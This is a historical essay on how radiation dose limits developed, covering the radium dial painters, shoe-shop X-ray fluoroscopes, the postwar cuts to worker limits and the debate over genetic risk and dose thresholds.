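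The Bureau appointed a committee of nine. It included Martland, Flinn and Failla, officials from the Navy and the Department of Labor, and one representative each from the U.S. Radium Corporation and the Radium Chemical Company. Robley Evans, a young physicist at MIT, had the most useful data of any member. He had found a reliable way to measure radium in living people. He measured the radon a person breathed out, used a Geiger counter to detect gamma rays from the radon that decayed inside the body, and added the two amounts. Federal physicists who tested dial painters in 1929 and 1930 had used an electroscope with a probable error of 0.3 microcurie, so they could not have enforced a limit of 0.1 microcurie.

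By 1940 Evans and his colleagues had dependable measurements of 27 people, many years after their exposure. They fell into two groups:

- Seven people carried 0.5 microcurie or less and had no symptoms.
- Twenty people carried between 1.2 and 23 microcuries, and all of them had symptoms.

The committee set the limit at 0.1 microcurie, a twelfth of the lowest amount found in an injured person and a fifth of the highest amount found in a healthy one. Proposals made in 1936, before accurate measurements existed, were for limits of 10 microcuries or 1 microcurie. Ten was well inside the range where everyone was ill, and one was only just below it.

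The committee set its margin by judgment rather than by formula. According to Coursey, the members looked for a level at which they would be perfectly comfortable if their own wives and daughters were the workers. They all agreed on 0.1, but left this reasoning out of the published rules.

The limit was more cautious than the factor of twelve suggests. The 27 people had been losing radium for 20 years or more, but the committee applied its figure to the amount in a worker's body at any time. By the 1955 formula, someone with 1.2 microcuries after 20 years would have had nearly 6 microcuries one year after a single intake. This comparison is rough because the painters absorbed radium gradually. Argonne National Laboratory estimated that the committee's choice added a safety factor of between 10 and 100.

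The rules, published in the National Bureau of Standards' *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941), required employers to test painters' breath for radon regularly. The limit was a trillionth of a curie per liter of breath, measured at least 12 hours after the worker left the workroom. A worker who reached it had to change jobs at once if the radon came from radium in her body. The committee also warned that plants should stay well below the limits for swallowed radium, radon in the air and gamma rays, because painters faced all three together, while the evidence for each limit came from people exposed to only one.

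Seven healthy people were still a very small sample. If radium at their level had injured a third of those who carried it, there would have been about a 6 percent chance that none of the seven had symptoms. The committee's case depended more on the 20 people who were ill, and on the gap between their radium levels and the committee's limit.

### Following 2,383 people

After the war, MIT and Argonne searched for former dial painters, patients and tonic drinkers. They used employment lists, city directories and old factory photographs, in which one woman could often name the others. They also exhumed more than 100 bodies. The two programs merged at Argonne in 1969. By the end of 1990, researchers had measured the radium in 2,383 exposed people and identified another 4,292 they had not measured.

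The two cancers that stood out were bone sarcoma and carcinoma of the sinuses or of the air cells in the bone behind the ear. Radium in the skull gives off radon, which collects in those air spaces and irradiates their lining.

| | Bone sarcoma | Head carcinoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases among the 2,383 people measured | 64 | 32 |
| Cases among all 6,675 people identified | 85 | 37 |
| Earliest case after first exposure | 5 years | 19 years |
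| Lowest amount absorbed, in microcuries | 100 | 78 |

Of the people who developed bone sarcoma, the one with the lowest radium dose was a woman who began painting dials in 1918 and was diagnosed in 1981. She had absorbed about 82 microcuries of ordinary radium (radium-226) and 7 of radium-228, a cheaper form that the Orange plant used from 1919. Argonne counted each microcurie of radium-228 as 2.5 because it was more effective at causing bone sarcoma, so her total was about 100. None of the 2,101 people who had absorbed less developed a bone sarcoma.

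The figure for head carcinoma leaves out a man with a calculated intake of only 26 microcuries. His father, a doctor, had given him a daily glass of radium water when he was a small boy. Growing bone probably sheds radium quickly, so the calculation must have underestimated how much he absorbed by an unknown amount.

These are amounts absorbed, not amounts still in the body. Someone who absorbed 82 microcuries as a young woman could have had little more than the limit left in her bones by old age. A chemist named Seil, who volunteered for an early radium experiment, absorbed about 73 microcuries and had 0.15 left when he died some 36 years later. A low reading late in life therefore did not prove that the exposure had been safe. The limit protected people because it applied from the start, when someone who had absorbed that much would have been far above it.

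Other diseases were less clearly linked to radium. Leukemia was the obvious candidate because bone surrounds the marrow, but a study of 2,696 female dial workers found nine cases, when about eight would have been expected without radium. Breast cancer was more common than expected at some plants, but researchers could not convincingly link it to either the radium or the gamma rays. Among 1,301 women who started work before 1930, 85 died of the two radium cancers and 724 of other causes, against 755 expected. That comparison leaves out some of the earliest painters, who had swallowed very large amounts of radium and died too soon to enter the study.

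Women who started work between 1930 and 1949 provide the closest thing to a test of the new working conditions. Among 1,242 of them, 350 died, compared with 343 expected deaths, and none developed either radium cancer. Most had far less radium in their bodies than the early painters. Some who started before 1941 must have had more than 0.1 microcurie, since the federal survey of 1929 and 1930 had found as much as 3.5 microcuries in painters hired after 1926.

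### Evans and his critics

Evans believed the data showed a "practical threshold". By 1974 he had dose estimates for 503 people whose skeletons had received less than 1,000 rad, and none of them had a tumor. Above that dose, 19 of 67 did, or 28 percent. He excluded another 35 people, 24 of whom had tumors, as unsuitable for the statistics. The tumors seemed to take longer to appear as the dose fell, so even if a low dose could start a cancer, a person below some dose would die of something else first.

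Critics replied that the low-dose group was too small to rule out a straight-line relationship between dose and tumor risk. In 1970 a researcher named Goss calculated what such a line would predict. He assumed that 0.09 percent of people would get these tumors without any radium and 1.09 percent would at 138 rad. He chose 138 rad because he calculated that a worker would receive that dose by taking in radium every day and reaching the 0.1 microcurie limit after 50 years. If his line was right, a working lifetime under the limit could give about one worker in 100 a tumor.

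Goss's line predicted 3.4 tumors among 406 people with doses below 1,200 rad, and there were none. If the line was correct, the chance of seeing no tumors was 3.1 percent, or 1.9 percent with the Argonne cases added. Both figures are below the 5 percent cutoff that many scientists use to reject a hypothesis, but Goss thought the evidence was not strong enough to reject the line.

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin proposed another line in 1971, on which every 10 rad added as much risk as a person had without any radium. They tested it separately in each dose range that had no tumors, and it fit each time. But the test was weak because the groups were so small that the line predicted few tumors in each, and finding none was unsurprising. Evans tested the line against all the data together and calculated that, if it were correct, the chance of so large a mismatch was less than one in 200 million.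 This ruled out their line, but not every possible line at low doses.

A strict threshold at 1,000 rad also had problems. Argonne later estimated that one dial painter who developed a head carcinoma had received 862 rad. Robert Thomas, who managed the radium program in its last years, calculated thresholds of 390 to 620 rad, though he still recommended 1,000.

The last Argonne analysis, from 1994, covered 1,530 female dial workers, of whom 46 had bone sarcomas. The risk rose roughly as the amount absorbed raised to the power of 3.15. On such a curve, halving the amount absorbed divides the risk by about nine, and cutting it to a tenth divides the risk by about 1,400. A curve with a threshold at 79 microcuries fitted equally well. For someone who absorbed a small fraction of that amount, the added risk is at or very near zero on both curves.

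The case for a straight line was better for head carcinomas, but the group had only 19 of them, too few to tell one curve from another. The critics were also right that the absence of tumors was weaker evidence than it seemed. If none of 2,101 people develops a bone sarcoma, the average risk in the group is probably below about one in 700. The risk without any radium is only about half that, so an added risk of, say, one in 5,000 would have been undetectable.

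### A second look at the same workers

More than 1,000 of the people with measured radium burdens were still alive when the Department of Energy ended the Argonne program in 1993. Martinez and colleagues have resumed the study with 3,276 dial painters and handlers who started work before 1950, tracking deaths through 2019. By 2021 they had confirmed that 86 percent had died, so the new study can cover nearly all of their lives.

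Researchers have estimates of radium intake for 1,558 of the workers and are recalculating the doses. The old formulas treated everyone's bones alike, but the new model will account for differences in bone growth and loss by age and sex. It will also estimate doses to the brain, so that the researchers can look for dementia and Parkinson's disease as well as cancer. The 2021 paper describes the study's design, and the risk estimates are still to come. A separate study of old blood slides from 166 radium workers found that one type of abnormal white blood cell became more common as the marrow dose rose, following an S-shaped curve. The curve suggests a threshold for this change in blood cells rather than for cancer.

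### Why this limit lasted

The radium committee had much better evidence than the X-ray committees, which could not match injuries to doses. Radium stays in the bones, so Evans had been able to measure each person's radium directly, usually 20 years or more after exposure, when many of the delayed injuries had already appeared. From these measurements the committee could see roughly where harm began, and it set its limit well below that.

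The shape of the curve also helped. If risk rises in a straight line, a limit ten times lower leaves a tenth of the risk, and a later committee may decide that this is still too much. If bone sarcoma follows the steep curve, the same margin removes almost all of the risk. The committee could not have known the curve's shape from 27 people, so it was partly lucky.

Employers could also meet a strict limit at almost no cost by keeping brushes away from painters' lips, since most of the radium had entered their bodies through their mouths. The National Bureau of Standards told employers that they could protect workers without reducing output. The companies therefore had little reason to push for a higher limit. By 1960, when Evans defended the limit before Congress, it had already served as a reference point for other substances that settle in bone, including the plutonium of the wartime bomb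 program.

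## The 1920s to the 1960s: X-ray machines in shoe shops

A dose limit protects only the people it is applied to. The radium rules required employers to test dial painters regularly, but in the same decades shoe shops in North America and Europe X-rayed their customers' feet with no such checks. For more than twenty years, no limit covered the customers, and nobody enforced one for the clerks. One fitting could give a child's feet more radiation than the 1950 rules allowed a radiation worker's hands to receive in three months.

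### How the machine worked and how shops sold it

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet about four feet tall with an opening near the floor. The customer stood on a ledge and put both feet, in the new shoes, into the opening. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a catalog entry from the radiation museum of Oak Ridge Associated Universities, describes an X-ray tube running at about 50 kilovolts directly under the feet, with only a millimeter of aluminum in between. The rays passed up through the shoes and feet to a fluorescent screen, which showed the bones and the outline of the shoe. The cabinet usually had three viewing ports on top, so a child, a parent and the clerk could look at once. The clerk could set the timer from 5 to 45 seconds, and the usual setting was 20.

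Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, had built a similar device during the First World War to examine soldiers' feet without taking off their boots. He showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention in 1920 and sold it for $900. Two companies, Adrian in Milwaukee and Pedoscope in England, were soon making their own. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

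Lowe promised in his patent application that parents could see for themselves whether a shoe would "injure and deform the sensitive bones and joints", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation*. Pedoscope's founder, O. C. Hartridge, was franker with retailers. According to Smithsonian's *Here's Looking at You, Kids*, he wrote in 1937 that the machine impressed customers and put "the onus on them" when they insisted on the wrong shoes.

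There is little sign that the machine improved the fit. Articles in the shoe trade press seldom claimed that it did, perhaps because it showed the foot only from above, as the Wisconsin Historical Society's *X-Ray Shoe Fitting Machine* points out. The standard history, Duffin and Hayter's *Baring the Sole* (2000), describes its benefit to fit as purported and calls the machine "an elaborate form of advertising designed to sell shoes". The advertising was good because children loved the machine. Salespeople also recommended a foot X-ray every year or even every quarter, according to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025), an article by a curator at The Henry Ford museum.

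### Why the hospital limits did not reach the shops

The limits of the 1930s were advice from radiologists and physicists to people who worked with X-rays and radium. The American committee had no power to inspect hospitals or shops. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had no authority over devices that emit radiation until 1971, as AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017) explains.

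A clerk who ran an X-ray machine every day was arguably an X-ray worker, so the American tolerance dose of 0.1 R a day could have applied to him. But someone would have had to measure the machine's radiation, and shops had no physicist to do that. Customers had no limit, since general limits for the public came only around 1960.

Other fluoroscopes outside hospitals also went uncontrolled. The American dose limit was already at least seven years old when, according to The Henry Ford, 57 workers at a California shipyard suffered mutilating injuries between 1941 and 1943 after using the company's first-aid fluoroscope.

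As early as 1925, Christina Jordan, whose husband was a pioneer of X-ray diagnosis, wrote to *The Times* of London about the radiation that shop clerks were receiving. She said that the public honored a scientist killed by radiation as a martyr to science, but that a "martyr to commerce" was in a different position. Charles Baber, a London shoe merchant, replied the next day that he had used a machine since 1921 and had seen no harm to himself or his employees. The manufacturer added that the National Physical Laboratory had tested and certified the machine, which "should be conclusive evidence" that it was safe. The exchange appears in *When x-rays were all the rage, a trip to the shoe store* (Marsh, 2020).

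Baber's argument had the same weakness as the hospital surveys of the 1920s, since four years was too short for most cancers to appear. The certificate did not prove the machine safe either, because in 1925 there was no agreed unit of dose and no official dose limit for the laboratory to test it against.

### The voluntary standard of 1946

The American Standards Association, a private body that wrote technical standards for industry, set the first American dose standard for the machines in 1946. It allowed the feet 2 R in a five-second exposure and limited children to 12 such exposures a year, for a total of 24 R. According to Marsh, the association's X-ray safety code also set a limit of 0.1 R a day, so a customer's feet could receive twenty times that amount in five seconds. Feet can take much more radiation than the whole body can, but 2 R was still more than the weekly limit of 1.5 R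 later set for workers' hands.

The standard was also based on a five-second exposure, shorter than most customers got. At the usual timer setting of 20 seconds, a machine emitting the standard's 2 roentgens (R) every five seconds gave 8 R, a third of a child's allowance for the year.

Clerks could not tell how many exposures a child had already had at other shops. A British Pedoscope described in the Science Museum Group's *Pedoscope X-ray apparatus* carries a notice advising customers to have no more than 12 fittings a year, so customers had to keep count themselves. A child who tried on three pairs every quarter would reach 12 through ordinary shopping.

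New York State adopted similar requirements in 1948, and other states and cities began to follow. The manufacturers wanted to avoid a different rule in every city, so they asked a national association of government industrial hygienists for uniform guidance, which it wrote in 1950. They could then advertise that their machines complied. An Adrian advertisement of the late 1940s had already cited "full compliance" with the 1946 standard and a seal of commendation from *Parents' Magazine*. That claim was about new machines, and thousands of older ones were still in shops.

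### What the surveys found

The first systematic survey, in Detroit in 1948, covered 43 machines, according to Marsh. Readings at the feet ranged from 16 to 75 R a minute. ORAU gives the same range, citing Duffin and Hayter. The Henry Ford attributes that range to only a little over 20 percent of the Detroit machines, which would make such readings less typical.

Other measurements were made independently of those in Detroit. On September 1, 1949, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles about the machines. In the first, Charles Williams of the Harvard School of Public Health reported readings of 0.5 to 5.8 R a second at the feet from twelve machines in use. In a 1996 newsletter for radiation safety specialists, Dade Moeller gave a narrower range from measurements made in the late 1940s.

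| | R a minute at the feet | R in 5 seconds | R in 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 standard | 24 | 2 | 8 |
| Detroit survey, 1948 | 16 to 75 | 1.3 to 6.3 | 5 to 25 |
| Williams, 1949 | 30 to 348 | 2.5 to 29 | 10 to 116 |
| Moeller's summary | 21 to 42 | 1.8 to 3.5 | 7 to 14 |

All of Williams's readings were above the voluntary standard, and the highest was more than fourteen times that level. Moeller noted that more than 60 percent of the machines inspected at the time exceeded the standard.

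At the Detroit rates, a 20-second fitting gave the feet between 5 and 25 R. The 1950 limits allowed a worker's hands 1.5 R a week, so a single fitting delivered as much as those limits allowed in three and a half to seventeen weeks. But a worker could receive the weekly dose all year, for a total of about 75 R, well above what a customer would receive from one fitting a year. Twelve 20-second fittings came to between 64 and 300 R. Leon Lewis and Paul Caplan, writing in *California Medicine* in January 1950, gave 300 R as a dose that could disturb the growth of a child's foot.

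In the second *New England Journal* article, Louis Hempelmann, also of Harvard, warned that uncontrolled use of the machines could interfere with the growth of children's feet and damage the skin and bone marrow. He called these "potential dangers" in his title, and he based his warning on the known effects of radiation at such doses rather than on injuries to customers.

### Stray radiation

Some radiation also leaked or scattered out of the cabinet. Williams measured more than 0.1 R an hour ten feet in front of one machine. In 1950 H. Bavley reported an average of 0.114 R an hour at a height of 18 inches, five feet in front of the machines he tested, and 0.06 R an hour close to their sides.

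Actual doses were lower than these hourly rates suggest, because the tube ran for only seconds at a time. The Road Home's *Forty years of x ray vision in Port Angeles WA* (2018), a local history article, quotes a claim that someone in the waiting chairs could receive the permissible daily dose in an hour. At 0.1 R an hour, that is correct only if the beam stays on for the whole hour, which would take 180 fittings of 20 seconds each. A clerk who stood five feet in front of Bavley's average machine for 20 such fittings would receive about 0.013 R, roughly an eighth of the American daily limit.

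Lewis and Caplan's figures for sales staff agree with this. At pelvis height, the clerks received 0.0071 R a week on average and 0.095 R at most, or roughly 4 mSv and nearly 50 mSv over a working year. Both were within the limits of the time, although the higher figure is more than twice today's average limit for workers.

The clerks' hands were in much more danger. Many clerks squeezed the shoe while they looked at the screen, which put their hands in the beam, like those of the early X-ray operators. At the Detroit rates, a hand at the level of the feet would have received 1.5 R, a week's allowance, in one to six seconds.

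For customers, radiation to the rest of the body posed a greater cancer risk than the dose to the feet. Moeller put the dose to the pelvis at 30 to 170 millirem (0.3 to 1.7 mSv) per fitting. The present limit for the public is 1 mSv a year to the whole body, so a child who had several fittings a year might have exceeded it. The comparison is rough because the chest and head were farther from the tube and received less than the pelvis.

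### Few known injuries

ORAU knows of no reported injury to a shoe shop customer. Most of the known cases involve people who worked with the machines. A saleswoman who used one 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands. Bavley reported in 1950 that a shoe model was burned so severely that surgeons amputated her leg. In December 1957 the *British Medical Journal* published a case report, *Radiation Damage Caused by Shoe-fitting Fluoroscope* (Kopp, 1957). Fifty years later, two Wisconsin doctors suggested that a skin cancer on the sole of a foot might have come from one of the machines.

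The list is short for more than 14,000 machines and millions of customers, which is good evidence that ordinary fittings did not burn people. This is unsurprising, since even the highest rate Williams measured would have given only about a fifth of an erythema dose in 20 seconds.

The list is weak evidence about cancer. A child fitted in 1935 might develop a tumor in 1965, and neither the patient nor the doctor would have much reason to suspect a shoe shop's X-ray machine. Shops kept no records of who had used the machine, so researchers could not compare customers with people who had never used one. Unlike radium, X-rays leave nothing in the body to measure.

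Even perfect records might not have shown whether the machines caused cancer. If children each received 10 mSv to the whole body over several years of fittings, detecting the added cancers would take roughly ten million people. That is a hundred times as many as for 100 mSv, because the number needed grows with the square of the reduction in dose. The risk to any one customer was probably small, but there was little reason to accept it, since the machines had no medical benefit and helped little or not at all with fitting.

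### The bans

Local restrictions came first. From November 1950, Milwaukee, where the largest American manufacturer of the machines was based, regulated their placement and use in shops. The District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate them, and Massachusetts later required a licensed physician. Few shoe shops would have hired a physician, so such a rule was close to a ban. In 1957, Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines outright.

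Sources disagree about how many states banned the machines, and by when. Lawrence (2008) and AuntMinnie both count 33 states with bans by 1970 and say the other 17 restricted the machines, while the Wisconsin Historical Society counts 34 bans by 1960. Most American shops had given up their machines by about 1960. Insurance companies were pressing them to, and the machines had begun to put off the parents they had once attracted. Shop owners in Los Angeles had earlier said they kept the machines because parents demanded X-rays.

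Britain chose to modify the machines instead of banning them. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows an MP reminding the government that in June 1956 the Medical Research Council had called the machines undesirable except for special orthopedic purposes. In February 1958 another MP, Frank Allaun, asked whether their "gimmick value" was worth the risk to children, and noted that Sweden had recently banned them. In reply, the minister dismissed a Danish injury, possibly the one Kopp had just described, as an isolated case involving a faulty machine of a type not used in Britain (Hansard, 1958).

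The manufacturers and shops then agreed to safety requirements that took effect on July 1, 1958, with five years to modify existing machines, according to Hansard (1959). Asked whether five years was too long, the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, said that even unmodified machines were very unlikely to harm anyone. The main aim, he said in Hansard that March, was to keep the radiation that the machines added to natural levels as small as possible. He had some grounds for reassurance, since measurements published in 1956 had put the output of British machines at about a tenth of the American level. Duffin and Hayter found no British or Canadian law against the machines, and a few shops in both countries were still using them in 1970.

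## 1941 to 1959: two cuts in ten years

In the 1940s, the American atomic bomb program hired thousands of people to work near radiation. Its safety staff adopted the existing X-ray limit of 0.1 R a day. Between 1948 and 1958, the American committee and the ICRP cut the limit for workers twice, first to 0.3 R a week and then to an average of 5 rem a year. When they made the first cut, they had no evidence that exposure within the old limit had injured anyone. They made the second mainly because they feared inherited mutations, based on evidence from fruit flies and mice.

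### The wartime limit

From 1942 the radiologist Robert Stone ran the health division of the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor. The Nuclear Museum describes the division as small, isolated and dependent on the Army's project managers for money and permission to do research. Experts still disagreed about what dose was hazardous, but construction had already begun at the project's sites, so Stone's group was under pressure to accept the existing limits. In 1943 he called the medical monitoring of the project's workers "one vast experiment".

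Plutonium had no limit at first, because nobody had worked with it before. In 1944 the project's scientists derived one from the radium limit by calculating how much plutonium would give off alpha energy at the same rate as 0.1 microcurie of radium. The result was 5 micrograms, or 0.3 microcurie. After animal experiments comparing the toxicity of the two metals and where each settled in the body, the project cut the plutonium limit to 0.06 microcurie in 1945. The Hanford plant, which made the plutonium, lowered its own limit to 0.03 microcurie. This was a tenth of the original limit, reached in about a year, before any worker had time to develop a cancer.

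The X-ray limit was reviewed but not cut. Simeon Cantril, a radiologist, and Herbert Parker, a physicist, had worked together at a Seattle hospital before joining the project. They wrote their review in 1945, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued it as *The tolerance dose* (1947).

The limit under review was still based on Mutscheller's survey and a few similar ones. These covered X-rays and radium, but not the neutrons that reactors also produce.

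### The first cut

In December 1946 the American committee enlarged itself to deal with atomic energy and became the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP). It assigned the limit for external radiation to a subcommittee under Gioacchino Failla, who had supported the figure of 0.1 R in the 1930s. Stone and Parker joined from the bomb project. Hermann Muller and Curt Stern, two geneticists who studied mutations in fruit flies, also joined.

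The subcommittee held its first formal meeting in Chicago in June 1948. According to the National Bureau of Standards handbook of 1954, which contains its full report, the members made these decisions there:

- They cut the limit of 0.1 R a day by a factor of about two and restated it as a weekly dose, which a worker could receive all at once or in any number of smaller exposures.
- They chose the blood-forming organs as the most important tissue to protect and set their limit at 0.3 R a week. For calculation, they assumed that these organs lie 5 cm below the skin.
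- They set higher limits for the skin, hands and feet.
- They doubled the limit for workers over 45, who were unlikely to have more children.
- They agreed to write a rule for accidents in which someone received up to 25 R at once.

Failla took the figures to England that September, and his British counterparts informally accepted them. Scientists from the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to the main points at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1949, and the ICRP adopted them in London in July 1950. A French-language article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the ICRP's changes to the American text as editorial.

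This was mostly one committee's judgment, passed from meeting to meeting, although it looks like broad international agreement. Six of the nine ICRP members in London came from the three countries that had met at Chalk River. Two of the six, Lauriston Taylor and R. R. Newell, also sat on the NCRP.

In *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1951), published by the National Bureau of Standards, the ICRP set its limit at 0.3 R a week measured in free air, which it treated as equal to 0.5 R on the surface of the body and roughly 0.3 R at the blood-forming organs. Measured at the surface, this was half the old international limit until 1953, when the ICRP adopted the slightly higher American skin limit.

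The size of the American cut depended on the organ and the worker's age. Under the old rule, someone working five and a half days a week could receive a little over 0.55 R a week in the blood-forming organs. The new limit was 0.3 R, about 45 percent lower. The lens of the eye could have received perhaps 0.15 R a day under the old rule, or about 0.8 R a week, so its new weekly limit of 0.3 R was a cut of more than 60 percent. The committee said that workers over 45 would also be safer than before, but their limit for the blood-forming organs was doubled to 0.6 R a week, about what the old rule had allowed.

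The NCRP finished its report in 1949 but did not publish it until September 1954. Most of the people who needed the figures had been using them for years by then. *Maximum Permissible Dose*, an unsigned lesson from a US Army training course, explains that the committee wanted to try the report out on scientists and engineers before committing itself. The lesson refers to the problems "that we were obviously facing" in 1946, so its text probably came from someone on the committee.

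### Why they cut it

No injury under the old limit prompted the first cut. The American handbook says there was "no direct information indicating that 0.1 r/day is too high". Some radiologists had received considerably more, and the general impression in the profession was that it had not harmed them. The Army lesson also says that there was no new evidence of injury, and that people had often misunderstood the reason for the cut.

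The committee recognized that the absence of injuries was weak evidence of safety, because the limit was only about 14 years old and some injuries would take longer to appear. It gave several other reasons for caution.

One reason for the cuts was the number of people exposed. A risk too small to notice among a few thousand hospital workers could injure many people in a large nuclear industry, and a larger number of exposed parents would pass more mutations into the population.

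Unlike ordinary X-rays, those from the newest high-energy machines could deliver their largest dose deep inside the body, so a surface reading could now underestimate the dose to the organs.

Animal experiments had reduced confidence in the old safety margin. Mice and rats that received large daily doses died early, and extending that trend to lower doses suggested that about 0.1 R a day would also shorten life somewhat. Nobody had tested enough animals to check this, since detecting such a small effect would take thousands. The committee said it could not decide whether the extrapolation was justified, but it still counted the result as a reason to lower the limit.

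The committee also allowed for differences in sensitivity between people. In experiments on lethal doses, a few animals die at less than half the dose that kills the average animal, and a few survive more than twice that dose. If people vary as much at low doses, a limit that protects the average worker might not protect everyone.

The Army lesson adds a practical reason for halving the limit: employers could meet the lower one without unreasonable cost. It also reports that wartime experiments had "essentially upheld" the old limit, which seems to conflict with the handbook's claim that animal results had weakened the case for it. Both can be true if the experiments found no obvious injury at 0.1 R a day but showed a smaller safety margin than people had assumed.

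The ICRP went further than the Americans and said that 1 R a week "seems very close to the probable threshold for adverse effects", but it cited no study. Its view differed partly because it was discussing its own, somewhat higher limit and thinking especially of high-energy radiation.

Injuries did influence which organ the committees chose to protect. Herman March, an American radiologist, counted 14 leukemia cases among 299 radiologists whose deaths were reported between 1929 and 1948. That was 4.7 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent for other doctors. Nobody knew the radiologists' doses, so March's figures showed that radiation probably caused leukemia but not how much radiation it took. Some of the victims had felt healthy until leukemia appeared late in life, so the committees could not rely on workers to notice that they were receiving too much radiation.

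### From "tolerance" to "permissible"

The NCRP changed the name of the limit as well as the number. "Tolerance dose" implied a threshold, but Muller's work had convinced the committee that gene mutations had none, so no tolerance dose could exist if mutations counted as injuries. People had also started using the term, confusingly, for a dose whose harmful effects were merely tolerable.

The committee defined the replacement, "permissible dose", as a dose that "in the light of present knowledge, is not expected to cause appreciable bodily injury" during a person's lifetime. An injury was appreciable if the average person would object to it or competent doctors would consider it harmful. The maximum permissible dose was the highest dose that met this definition.

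The committee accepted that this left some risk, and that cutting the limit by another factor of two, or even ten, would not guarantee absolute safety. It aimed to make the risk about the same as in ordinary jobs without radiation, but it could not compare the two because it had no estimate of the chance of injury at 0.3 R a week. The members had to judge instead whether a worker who understood the situation would accept the risk.

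They argued that radiation was more acceptable than many other dangers, partly because any harm would probably appear only late in life. This delay also meant that if the limit was too high, nobody would find out for decades.

Despite the new term, the members had not entirely given up on thresholds. For effects other than mutations, they thought the body could repair damage almost as fast as a low dose caused it, which would delay an injury beyond the end of a normal life. They believed the new limits were well below the level at which repair would fall behind. They also worried that if every detectable change in the body counted as harm, better instruments would keep finding new changes, and committees might repeatedly lower the limit "for reasons that may prove to be invalid much later".

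Genetic damage did not determine the 1948 figure. Most mutations are recessive, so a child usually has to inherit the same damaged gene from both parents to be affected. The effect on later generations therefore depends on the total number of damaged genes in the population, whether they come from a few heavily exposed people or many lightly exposed ones. While radiation workers remained a tiny part of the population, their doses would change that total very little. The committee warned that this might not last, and that it might eventually have to limit the total dose a person accumulated before having children.

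### Muller's fruit flies

Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations. He irradiated male fruit flies and mated them with specially bred females. One of each female's two X chromosomes carried a gene for narrow eyes, a gene that killed any male that inherited it, and a feature that kept the two chromosomes from exchanging pieces.

Muller picked out the narrow-eyed daughters, which had one marked chromosome from the mother and one irradiated chromosome from the father. He mated each daughter in her own bottle. Half of her sons inherited the marked chromosome and died. The other half inherited the irradiated one and survived, unless the X-rays had produced a new lethal mutation on it. Muller could therefore count new lethal mutations by counting the bottles that contained daughters but no sons.

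Muller's heaviest doses raised the mutation rate to about 150 times its natural level. Later experiments found that mutations increased in a straight line with dose, at roughly three lethal mutations per 100 X chromosomes for every 1,000 R. His student S. P. Ray-Chaudhuri gave flies 400 R either in half an hour or over about a month, and the number of mutations was much the same. If flies could not repair the damage even when it accumulated slowly, there was little reason to expect a threshold.

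But 400 R is a large dose, about what a worker would receive in 27 years at the 1950 limit. Testing small doses directly was much harder. At 10 R, the straight line predicts about three extra mutations in 10,000 chromosomes, on top of about 20 that would occur naturally. A researcher would need to test nearly 200,000 chromosomes in each group to distinguish that increase from chance.

### Fallout and the Academy's report

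Public concern about genetic damage grew after March 1, 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, in radioactive fallout. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. In 1955, the US National Academy of Sciences began a study of the biological effects of atomic radiation, which produced six reports in 1956. The most influential was by the Committee on Genetic Effects of Atomic Radiation, which asked early in its summary whether radioactive dust would "harm our children, and their descendants".

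The geneticists found that fallout accounted for a small part of the public's radiation exposure. They estimated that over 30 years the average American's reproductive organs received about 4 R from natural sources, 3 R from medical X-rays and 0.1 R from fallout. A parallel inquiry in Britain also found that medical X-rays were the largest man-made source, although they added only about 22 percent to the natural dose.

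The committee assumed that mutations increased in proportion to dose, with no threshold. It thought the dose needed to double the natural mutation rate was probably between 30 and 80 R. If it was 40 R, 10 R to every parent would raise the rate by a quarter. The committee recommended keeping the population's average dose from man-made sources, accumulated by age 30, below 10 R. By that age, the average American had already had about half of their children. It also recommended that no individual receive more than 50 R to the reproductive organs by age 30, or more than another 50 R in the next ten years.

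A companion panel on medical effects also endorsed the 50 R figures, expecting them to keep any shortening of life very small and the risk of leukemia minimal. The panel noted that nobody had detected damage to the blood-forming organs in people who had stayed within the existing limits. But those limits had existed in their current form for only a few years.

Direct evidence from people only weakly supported the genetic fears. An early analysis of children born to atomic bomb survivors suggested that radiation had changed the ratio of boys to girls, but later analyses found no such effect. In December 1958 William Russell and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that mice had fewer mutations when they received a dose slowly than when they received it quickly. This contradicted the belief, based on experiments with flies, that only the total dose mattered. The result suggested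 that the Academy's committee had overestimated the danger from small daily doses, but it did not establish a threshold, because slow doses still caused mutations in the mice.

### Did the geneticists misrepresent their evidence?

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued since 2011 that they did. He is also a leading supporter of hormesis, the idea that small doses of some harmful agents are beneficial. He makes two main charges.

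The first concerns Muller's Nobel Prize lecture of December 1946, in which he said the evidence left no escape from the conclusion that there was no threshold dose for mutations. During the war, Stern's laboratory at the University of Rochester had been testing lower doses for the bomb project. Ernst Caspari gave flies 2.5 R a day for three weeks, about 52 R in all, and did not find a significant increase in mutations. Stern sent Muller the manuscript about a month before the lecture. Letters show that Muller took the result seriously enough to want the experiment repeated, but he did not mention it in the lecture. Calabrese considers the omission deliberate deception.

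Calabrese's second charge is that the Academy's geneticists concealed how much they disagreed. Members had separately estimated the genetic damage that a given dose would do to the American population, and their answers varied enormously. He says the committee left out some estimates, which made the rest look more consistent. He also cites letters in which members discussed funding for genetics research, and concludes that they had a motive to exaggerate the risk.

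Ralph Cicerone, then the Academy's president, and his colleague Kevin Crowley rejected the accusation in a letter to the journal that had published it. In a longer reply in 2016, the physicist Jan Beyea denied that the 1956 report was corrupt and argued that later Academy panels had reached their own conclusions about the linear model from mouse and human data. He thought American radiation protection would probably have adopted the model in the 1950s even without the geneticists' report.

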